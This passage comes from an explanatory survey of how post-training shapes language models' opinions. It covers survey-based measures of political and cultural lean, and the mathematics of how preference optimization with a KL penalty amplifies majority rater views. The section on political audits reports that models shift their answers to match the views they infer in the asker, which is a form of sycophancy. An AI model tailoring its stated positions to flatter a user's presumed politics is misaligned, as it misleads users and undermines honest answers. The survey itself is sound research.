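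It is also hard to say how much similarity is too much. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief still share a topic, a length and a chatty style. In Jiang and colleagues' data, such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request. This comparison still shows convergence, but much less than the first one suggests.

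Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. The next most common metaphors were a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver, followed by many rarer ones. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers that the original team supplied from 43 models. So one idea dominates by default, and others appear unprompted at low rates.

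It is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and people asked to complete "as busy as a" would probably also agree on one or two animals. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Rewording the request changed the default. Asking for the startling imagery of a poet, or telling the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, lowered the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Metaphors are also very different from moral disagreement, and a model that always compares time to a river may still argue either side about divorce.

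### One view, no view or several views

The measures so far don't distinguish a model whose stance varies from sample to sample from one that presents several positions in a single reply, and that difference matters for questions about ethics. Suppose someone asks a model whether the state should pay for fertility treatment. Four positions are common: pay for everyone, pay only for people who can't afford it, don't pay because of the cost, and don't pay because the treatment destroys embryos. The table compares four invented models by how much their stances vary across samples and how many of the four positions a single reply presents.

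| What the model does every time | Stance in each sample | Entropy of stances | Positions in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues that the state should pay for everyone | Support | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Declines to take a side and says no more | Neutral | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Sets out all four positions | Neutral | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Argues for one position, chosen afresh each time | Varies | Above 0 | 1 of 4 |

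The first three have equally narrow stance distributions, but the first promotes one view, the second withholds every view and the third tells the user about all of them. A judge that sorts answers into support, opposition and neutrality, as Bhatia and colleagues' did, distinguishes the first from the other two but not the second from the third.

Sorensen and colleagues can't make these distinctions because they measure only the probabilities of the answer letters. An assistant that would normally explain why people disagree about divorce still has to assign probabilities to those letters, so it appears to give one view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work showing that models' multiple-choice answers may not match what they write freely. The survey results are therefore best read as evidence of how an assistant answers when forced to choose.

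Results differ when models answer in free text. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, and sorted the replies into "yes", "no" and "both". The base version of Llama 2 mostly gave one side or the other. The post-trained models shifted strongly towards "both", and the chat version of Llama 2 was much more consistent in doing so from sample to sample. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, post-training reduced distributional pluralism (the samples became more alike) and increased Overton pluralism (each reply included more views).

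The same work found that the base model's replies also became more consistent when its prompt included some examples of assistant-style answers. This involves no training, so a base model can already do at least some of the narrowing when the context suggests that an assistant is speaking, as one would expect if the assistant is one of the characters it can reproduce.

A reply labeled as presenting "both" sides can still treat them unequally, for example by giving three careful paragraphs to the case for state funding and one dismissive sentence to the objection about embryos. A finer measure is the share of reasonable positions that a reply includes. The result still depends on whose positions count, because a reply can cover the views common in a country and omit those of a religious minority within it.

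Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of coverage into a benchmark with a measure called the OvertonScore. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a general framework for evaluating language models, they found a moderate negative correlation between the score and political neutrality, so models that appear more neutral tend to cover fewer viewpoints. That fits the difference between the second and third models in the table, since a model can stay neutral by saying very little. The correlation doesn't show what post-training contributes. Showing that would require the same measurement on matched base models. A base model would probably score badly anyway, since it tends to give one side per reply, even if its samples together covered every position.

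*Coordinates of Capability* describes a framework by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) that maps the range of political views a model will express and the point at which it refuses. The width of that range turned out to be a separate property from the model's average position, so refusals need their own measure. For example, two assistants could both have a centrist average position even if one would argue for either open or closed borders and the other would argue for neither.

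## Whose opinions are post-trained models closest to?

Most assistants answer American surveys more like Democrats than Republicans. The assistants studied on international surveys answer more like Americans than Jordanians or Nigerians. But no group's answers closely match the assistants' answers, and the lean can disappear or reverse when the prompt identifies the person asking.

### OpinionQA

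*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work follows. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy and trust in science. Pew records each respondent's age, income, education, religion and politics, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter.

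Santurkar and colleagues compared a model with a group using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Movement is the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale of options. Suppose the four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is at distance 1, and a model that always answers "not at all" is at distance 3. The Jensen-Shannon distance would be 1 for both, since neither model's answers overlap with the group's. They divide the Wasserstein distance by its maximum, here 3, and subtract the result from 1, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0. A model's representativeness for a group is its average score over all questions.

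Like the Jensen-Shannon distance, this score favours models that spread their answers, so it can fall after post-training just because the answers become more concentrated.

The table shows scores by education for davinci (the base version of GPT-3) and text-davinci-003 (a post-trained OpenAI model from 2022). Santurkar and colleagues ran the test with the options in Pew's order, then again with them shuffled.

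| Respondents' education | davinci, Pew's order | text-davinci-003, Pew's order | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.810 | 0.664 |
| High school graduate | 0.790 | 0.690 | 0.803 | 0.669 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.790 | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.683 |
| Associate's degree | 0.789 | 0.699 | 0.800 | 0.684 |
| College graduate | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.793 | 0.695 |
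| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.703 |

With shuffled options, davinci's score falls from 0.810 for people who didn't finish high school to 0.784 for postgraduates, while text-davinci-003's rises from 0.664 to 0.703. The same reversal appears when the options are in Pew's order. But every score is lower for text-davinci-003, so it is further from postgraduates than davinci was. It is "closest to the educated" only in that its score for them fell least, by 0.081 compared with 0.146 for people who didn't finish high school.

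The political pattern is similar. In Pew's order, davinci's scores range only from 0.768 for very liberal respondents to 0.792 for moderates. For text-davinci-003, they range from 0.661 for very conservative respondents to 0.721 for liberals.

Some of davinci's pattern may be noise, since random answers also look closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided. Noise is less likely to explain the reversal, because a model that answered at random would be closest to the same groups before and after post-training.

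Each of the 60 demographic groups matched the American public's answers better than any of the nine models did, and most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Every model represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, for example on approving of Joe Biden. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common answers among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups.

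The lean also varied by topic. Text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion, for example. For traits such as income and ideology, the group it was closest to overall was also the closest on an average of only 57.5 percent of topics, compared with 56.2 percent for the base model, davinci. If post-training had given the model one political outlook, this figure would probably have risen more.

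The reversal is hard to attribute to post-training in general. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so davinci isn't strictly the same model before post-training. AI21's post-trained model also kept the base models' ordering, with 0.812 for the least educated respondents and 0.789 for postgraduates.

### Beyond the United States

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They collected 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They tested one post-trained Anthropic model and scored the similarity between its answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions.

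The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from Americans' answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it in surveys. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

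Durmus and colleagues tested only the finished assistant, so their results don't show what post-training contributed. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, measured that contribution using two open base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and seven open models that developers had built from them, including intermediate stages. They compared each model's agreement with Americans to its agreement with people in six other countries, using the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven countries had answered.

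The base version of Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians on a 100-point scale, and the chat version agreed with them 4.5 points more. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. All the models showed this switch from Nigeria to the United States, while agreement with Germany and Australia relative to the United States didn't change significantly. These shifts are small, but they are better evidence about post-training than the OpinionQA comparison because each model's base version is known.

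Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models understood different kinds of English by having them guess a secret word from a player's hints in transcripts of a word-guessing game. The base models guessed only about 5 to 8 percent of the words correctly, with similar results for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Later preference optimization changed much less.

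### Political lean in 2025 and 2026

The left lean has persisted in newer models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 Pew questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions where the parties disagreed most. All six also scored left of centre on the Political Compass, a popular 62-statement quiz. The quiz has 36 statements that express right-wing views and 20 that express left-wing ones, so a tendency to agree with statements would move a model's score to the right.

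Then the researchers added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the sentence instead described the user as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 percent.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were already adapting to the person they assumed was asking. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, even with no cue. When asked to describe the person, they usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. On this account, part of the measured lean is sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's apparent views.

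The study's controls limit how much of the default lean this can explain. When the asker was presented as a retiree filling in a postal survey or an "ordinary American", the answers moved only slightly to the right, by less than a tenth of the shift for the conservative cue, so the models also lean left for people who aren't academics.

The conservative sentence is also ambiguous, because a model could take it as an instruction to answer as a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of this probably happened but doubt that it explains everything, partly because the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right. That correlation comes from six models, and a model that starts further left has further to move. If the models took the sentence as an instruction, the reversal shows that they can express conservative views on request. If they took it as information about the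 user, the reversal is evidence against a unified ethic, because a model with one ethic might use gentler words with a conservative but shouldn't reverse its answer.

Studies with other methods don't all find the same lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses role play over several turns instead of a questionnaire and scores models from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that this average wasn't statistically different from zero.

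*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers to abstract questions with their votes on real Swiss referenda. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models agreed most with parties on the left. On the referenda, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted "no" on 83 to 94 percent of referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer across languages 98 percent of the time, but a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50 percent of the time.

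A score near the centre can have several meanings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that models told to answer as a centrist give nearly the same answers as they do by default, even though their default answers, scored statement by statement, fall on the libertarian left. It also hypothesises that small models often score near the centre because they barely respond to the content of the statements.

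Developers have begun to define political bias themselves. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points to guidelines that OpenAI published in 2025, and notes that many audits still use multiple-choice questions or a single prompt. Even-handedness, a natural goal for a developer, differs from closeness to a group. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against rent control, but supports rent control whenever a survey forces it to choose. Its essays are even-handed but its answers on OpinionQA lean left, so a developer and an outside auditor could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. A developer also has an interest in the result of a test that it designs and runs, so independent replication matters.

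### Where could the lean come from?

One possible source of a post-trained model's opinions is the base model's training text. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found a left lean on the Political Compass in every model it tested, and gives training data as the likely cause because models with different designs learn from similar text. But the base model davinci didn't lean left in the OpinionQA results, which suggests that training data isn't the whole explanation. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar says that models trained only on internet text tend towards less educated, lower-income or conservative views. Base models from 2025 may differ because they are already trained on assistant-style text.

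The people who rate answers during post-training may also influence a model's opinions. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of educated and liberal people and represented people over 65 poorly. They warn that this doesn't establish a cause, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or contractors it used for its commercial models.

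Other evidence weakens the simplest version of this account. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions a model's answers resembled, even though their raters were mostly North Americans who roughly matched the US Census. Ryan and colleagues found that all four chat models they studied moved towards American opinions, although the preference ratings for three of them came from GPT-4 rather than people.

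The developers of those three models also used answers written by OpenAI's models for much of the supervised fine-tuning, so any lean in the older models could have passed to the newer ones. Ryan and colleagues studied part of this process in Starling, a chat model whose reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings. They gave the reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. For the countries that Gallup also asks Americans about, the reward model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' ratings in 2017 and 0.85 with those in 2023.

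But the language model trained with that reward model didn't pick up the ranking. Its preferences among countries stayed close to those of its base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that its training prompts don't cover. A preference for American views might therefore spread through prompts about politics or family life without affecting opinions about flags. (Controlled training on the views of known groups tests such paths more directly.)

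Written guidelines had little visible effect in the one case with evidence. Anthropic trained the GlobalOpinionQA model partly on a short list of principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers were still closer to Americans' than to most other people's. Durmus and colleagues judge the principles insufficient, but no version was trained on different principles for comparison, so we can't tell how much further the model's answers would otherwise have been from those of the rest of the world.

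The way a model answers may also look like a political position. Refusals can't explain the OpinionQA results, because text-davinci-003 chose the "refused" option only about 2 percent of the time and Santurkar and colleagues left that option out of the scores. Hedging is a more plausible explanation. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3 percent and "morally unacceptable" only 0.8 percent, while about 31 percent of Americans choose the latter. The hedge is closer to the liberal view, because someone who thinks such sex is always wrong would reject it. Similarly, the two models that voted "no" on nearly every Swiss referendum sided with whichever party opposed a change because of a habit of caution.

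### What closeness to a group can't show

Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether multiple-choice results carry over to conversations. There are some signs that the lean does carry over. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites one study in which text from language models resembled the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republicans, and another in which users perceived a leftward slant in models' responses. But the Swiss results show that a model's lean on abstract questions may not predict its answers about a particular law, and open-ended answers often present both sides. A survey score is therefore weak evidence of what a model would tell a user who asks for advice.

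A model can match people's survey answers without sharing their reasons. A devout Catholic may want to ban commercial surrogacy because she thinks it separates procreation from marriage, and a socialist feminist may want to ban it because she thinks it exploits poor women. If a model gives the same survey answer as both women, it scores as equally close to both on that question, but the score can't show whether the model would give either woman's argument or apply her principle to egg donation.

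Group averages also hide disagreement within a country or party. Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from Russia would answer the question about sex between unmarried adults. The model's probability for "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8 to 73.9 percent. Its explanation was that Russians hold conservative views and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage. In the survey, about 31 percent of Russians called it unacceptable and 42 percent called it acceptable. The model gave "acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent.

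## Why does optimizing for human preferences amplify majority views?

People who rate a model's answers often disagree, but preference optimization doesn't reproduce their disagreement. With the settings developers usually choose, a model trained to the optimum would give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is slim.

### How a split among raters becomes a reward gap

Suppose a father who is worried about his teenage daughter asks whether he may read her diary. Answer A says he may, answer B says he shouldn't, and 60 percent of raters prefer A.

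Developers usually pool such judgments and fit the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that only the gap between two scores affects which answer a rater prefers:

P(a rater prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With two answers, this happens when the predicted probability equals p, the share of raters who chose A. Solving for the gap gives

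r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the diary question, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. An even split gives a gap of 0, an 80/20 split gives 1.386, and the gap grows without limit as the raters approach unanimity.

So far nothing has amplified the majority. The gap records the split exactly, and anyone who knows it can recover the 60 percent.

### What the best policy does with the gap

A policy is the model regarded as a set of probabilities for its possible answers. Preference optimization looks for the policy that maximizes

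expected reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by λ. The KL divergence is the sum, over all answers, of the policy's share times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the starting model's share. It is zero when both models give every answer the same share. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't strictly a base model.

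Let b be the starting model's share of answer A and x the new policy's share. The quantity to maximize is then

x·r(A) + (1 − x)·r(B) − λ[x ln(x/b) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − b))]

Moving a little more probability to A earns extra reward in proportion to the gap, but it also changes the penalty. At the best value of x, the two effects cancel:

r(A) − r(B) = λ[ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(b/(1 − b))]

Replacing the gap with ln(p/(1 − p)) and rearranging gives

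x/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ)

The model's new odds for A are its old odds multiplied by the (1/λ)th power of the raters' odds. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and apply it to RLHF and DPO, which have the same ideal solution. They report that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power.

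The table shows how often the ideal policy gives answer A.

| Raters who prefer A | Starting model's share of A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% | almost 100% |

With λ = 0.01, a 51 to 49 split among raters is enough to make the model give the majority's answer almost every time. In the last row, the model initially favors B by 90 to 10, but at λ = 0.1 a 60 percent majority for A reverses that preference.

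Papers on this subject use conflicting symbols for the penalty weight, which is λ in this section. Slocum and colleagues write it as β, but Dierking and colleagues use β for 1/λ, so a large β means a strong penalty in the first paper and a weak one in the second. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses λ for the reciprocal of the weight. Below, λ is always the weight itself, so a smaller λ means a weaker penalty.

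With more than two answers, optimizing for human preferences can amplify an answer that most people don't rank first. Slocum and colleagues extend their result using the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to longer lists, and show that the amplification depends on the share of people who rank each answer first. Suppose four answers are the first choice of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of raters, and the starting model gives all four equally often. At λ = 0.1 the ideal policy gives the leading answer about 75 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.01 almost always, although 70 percent of raters preferred another answer.

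*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which studies reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning, proves that a KL penalty always leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give, and concludes that this prevents collapse. The minority's answer therefore never disappears entirely, but its probability can be very small. For the diary question with λ = 0.01 and an even start, the ideal policy would choose answer B about once in 400 quadrillion replies.

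In the ideal solution, other outlooks can survive post-training, because training only changes how often the starting model's answers appear. Two replies that earn the same reward keep the same relative odds, so if all the arguments for a child's privacy score equally low, they become rarer together. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so a policy could give answer A almost always by default and still argue well for privacy when a user asked it to. Such a policy would have a dominant persona over an intact mixture. Real networks share parameters across prompts, though, and Dierking and colleagues found that training towards one view can also weaken a model's grasp of the opposing one.

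### When the raters disagree for a reason

Raters can split 60/40 because they hold two different moral views, or because they share one view and some of them judge carelessly. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same reward gap in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as a problem of "hidden context", meaning whatever influences a judgment but is missing from the data, such as which rater made it.

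Amplifying the majority view helps when raters disagree because of careless errors. Slocum and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, which can be right more often than any single voter. They trained on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers in which two raters disagree 37 percent of the time, and they cite work attributing much of this disagreement to random noise. If every pair of answers divided the raters in the same proportion, that rate would mean a split of about 75 to 25. Giving the careless answer a quarter of the time would make an assistant worse. But if the 25 percent were devout and the 75 percent secular, amplification would remove a religious view.

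According to Slocum and colleagues, the hidden-context analysis treats reward learning as a Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The Borda winner can differ from the answer that most people prefer. In an invented example, a woman asks whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed. Of every 100 raters, 60 rank "tell him" first, "tell him only if he asks" second and "keep it from him" last. The other 40 rank "only if he asks" first, "keep it from him" second and "tell him" last.

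"Tell him" earns 120 points, "only if he asks" earns 140 and "keep it from him" earns 40. The compromise, "only if he asks", wins even though 60 percent of the raters prefer telling him outright. If raters compare all the pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores put the answers in the same order, with the compromise about 0.31 ahead of "tell him". The ideal policy then recommends the compromise about 95 percent of the time, assuming all three answers start out equally likely and λ = 0.1. If the raters had compared only "tell him" with "only if he asks", the policy would have recommended telling him 98.3 percent of the time.

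Preference optimization therefore amplifies whichever view gets the highest fitted reward. When there are several answers, the developer's choice of which pairs to compare can change which view that is. The Plackett-Luce result avoids this problem by assuming that one set of scores fits everyone's choices, which is false in the example.

Optimizing for human preferences amplifies the views held by most of the raters. If most raters come from one country or class, it makes that group's leanings the model's default, whether or not the model's users share them.

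### Does the KL penalty cause the problem?

Several papers attribute this effect to the KL penalty, and Slocum and colleagues do so explicitly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trace a bias to KL regularization in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call its extreme case "preference collapse". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the claim in their title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Dierking and colleagues cite that paper, along with work by Xiao's and Siththaranjan's groups, as showing that standard methods can turn a small reward gap into a strong preference.

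The wording is easy to misread, because a stronger penalty produces less collapse. The real complaint is that one number does two jobs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states the identity behind this:

−KL(policy, starting model) = entropy of the policy + average log-probability of its answers under the starting model

The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards staying close to the starting model's output. Because a single λ weights both terms, a developer who wants to preserve the raters' 60/40 split has to set λ = 1, which also ties the model closely to its starting point. In the table above, the model that began with 10 percent for A reaches only 14.3 percent.

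Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to maximizing expected reward itself. They analyse a model trained on reward with no KL penalty. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average, and its learning signal is that advantage times its current probability. Suppose two good answers earn 1 each and a muddled one earns 0, and the model gives them 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.3. But the signal is 0.12 for the first good answer and 0.09 for the second, so the first gains probability faster, which strengthens its signal relative to the second's and widens the gap further.

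Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective, even between equally good answers. But their feedback loop requires a worse answer. If all the answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

The two theories differ on what happens to equally rewarded answers. Slocum and colleagues describe where training with a KL penalty would end if it ran to the optimum, with such answers keeping their starting odds. Sinha and colleagues describe the path that training takes without the penalty, in which the more common answer takes over. This second case resembles the last stage of Olmo 3's training, where Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty.

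*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* adds a third mechanism, which applies when the network can't express the ideal policy. Suppose a starting model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, with many different correct answers, and a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1. The ideal policy would keep the full variety of correct answers and drop the wrong ones. Say the best varied policy the network can reach is right 96 percent of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.36 from the starting model. A narrow policy that always gives the same correct answer, which the starting model gave 5 percent of the time, has a KL divergence of 3.0.

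At λ = 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.96 − 0.036 = 0.924 and the narrow one scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. At λ = 0.01, the narrow policy scores higher, 0.97 to 0.956. These figures are invented, and the paper's prediction is qualitative. On this account, a weak penalty can reduce a model's variety even when no rater prefers one good answer to another.

### How closely does real training follow the formula?

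The formula describes a perfect optimum, and developers stop training long before they could be sure of reaching it. If the formula held exactly at the usual settings, a model would give nearly the same answer every time to any question on which raters lean 60/40. But the assistants in Sorensen and colleagues' survey comparison kept roughly half of their base models' entropy, even though their post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, which can itself reduce variety.

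Dierking and colleagues ran a more direct test. They used 2,953 two-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to defend one's view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, each with two opposing poles. For each dimension and pole, they trained reward models on three invented populations of raters, one unanimous, one leaning 75/25, and one leaning 55/45. They trained Llama 3.1 with each reward model at eight penalty weights and counted how often it chose the majority's side on questions it hadn't seen.

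The middle columns compare the gap that Bradley-Terry would give for each split with the typical gaps that the reward models learned.

| Raters | Ideal gap | Learned gaps (medians) | Majority's side, λ = 0.2 | Majority's side, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unlimited | 0.08 to 0.50 | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 0.03 to 0.26 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 0.01 or less | 47% | 70% |

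As broadly predicted, a weaker penalty moved the model towards the majority's side, and at the weakest setting raters who split 75/25 had the same effect as unanimous ones. The shift also appeared in free-text answers, though training used only multiple-choice questions. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the rewarded side, the average answer after training with unanimous raters rose from 4.42 at λ = 0.2 to 6.16 at λ = 0.001.

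The learned gaps were far smaller than the ideal ones, partly because each reward model had only six or seven training updates. This is one reason the effect needed such small values of λ. The comparison with the ideal gap is loose because the disagreement came from flipping the label on a random quarter (or 45 percent) of the questions. A reward model never saw two raters disagree about the same question, so it had to infer the majority view across questions.

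At 55/45, the twelve reward models on average gave the majority's option the higher score on only about two-thirds of the unseen questions. The trained model then chose the majority's side on a similar share, 70 percent. The weak penalty seems to have amplified the reward models' mistakes as readily as the raters' lean.

Some runs also stayed closer to the starting point than the formula predicts. One reward model scored answers that deferred to authority higher by a median of 0.42. At λ = 0.1, this should multiply the odds of a deferential answer by about 67, enough to make it the more likely answer unless the language model chose the anti-deferential one more than 98.5 percent of the time before training. But the language model still leaned against deference after training. Either its initial lean was stronger than that, or training ended short of the optimum.

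At the weakest penalties, λ = 0.002 and 0.001, about a third of the model's free-text answers were also malformed, so a developer couldn't use these settings in a product. The results there are more reliable evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a deployed assistant.

In real preference data, raters usually compare answers that differ in clarity, length, accuracy and tone as well as in the view they express, and all of these differences affect the reward gap. Suppose raters lean 60/40 towards the view in answer A, but answer B is better written and good writing is worth 1.0 in reward. B then leads by 0.595. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and λ = 0.1, the ideal policy chooses B, which expresses the minority view, 99.7 percent of the time. Comparing two answers that express the same view adds no signal about views, and Bhatia and colleagues report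 that the value differences within common preference data are small. Amplification of majority views is therefore likely to be strongest where raters judge answers mainly on the position taken.

### Where DPO departs from its ideal

DPO has no separate reward model, so a trained policy implies its own rewards. The implied reward for an answer is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. If the network could express any set of probabilities, minimizing the DPO loss on enough data would give the solution above.

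Where raters are unanimous, the ideal gap is unlimited, so the formula predicts complete collapse for any λ. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on unanimous labels, the model almost always took the trained side by default, at every setting from λ = 2 to λ = 0.05.

But no real network can express every set of probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks the nearest rewards the network can express, where the distance depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

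Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number, θ. The answers' probabilities are in the ratio e^θ to e^−θ to 1, so they are equal at θ = 0, and raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose the raters compare only the first and third answers, and the first wins 73 percent of the time. With λ = 1, DPO raises θ to 1 to match, and the probabilities become 66.5, 9.0 and 24.5 percent. The best answer has fallen from a third to 9 percent because of comparisons that didn't involve it, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85.

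According to Gopalan and colleagues, DPO can lower the average reward in this way, but RLHF with a correct reward model can't. Their general analysis assumes a large λ, which keeps the model near its starting point, so it doesn't show how often DPO does this at the usual settings. Still, DPO could amplify a view most raters reject if the dataset seldom compares that view with the one they prefer.

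Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to bring DPO closer to the RLHF solution. In their experiments, it matched unseen human preferences better than DPO did. AuxDPO corrects DPO's estimate but doesn't protect minority views, because the RLHF solution also amplifies the majority.

### Objectives that leave room for the minority

Slocum and colleagues separate the two jobs of the KL penalty. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps λ as the weight on closeness to the starting model and adds a separate weight, α, on entropy. The ideal solution becomes

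x/(1 − x) = (b/(1 − b))^(λ/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

When α equals λ, this is ordinary RLHF or DPO. For the diary question with an even start and λ = 0.1, doubling α to 0.2 lowers the share of answer A from 98.3 to 88.4 percent, and raising α to 1 brings it to 60 percent, matching the raters. The starting model also has less influence when α = 1 and λ = 0.1 than when both are 1. A model that starts with 10 percent for A ends at 54.6 percent in the first case and 14.3 percent in the second.

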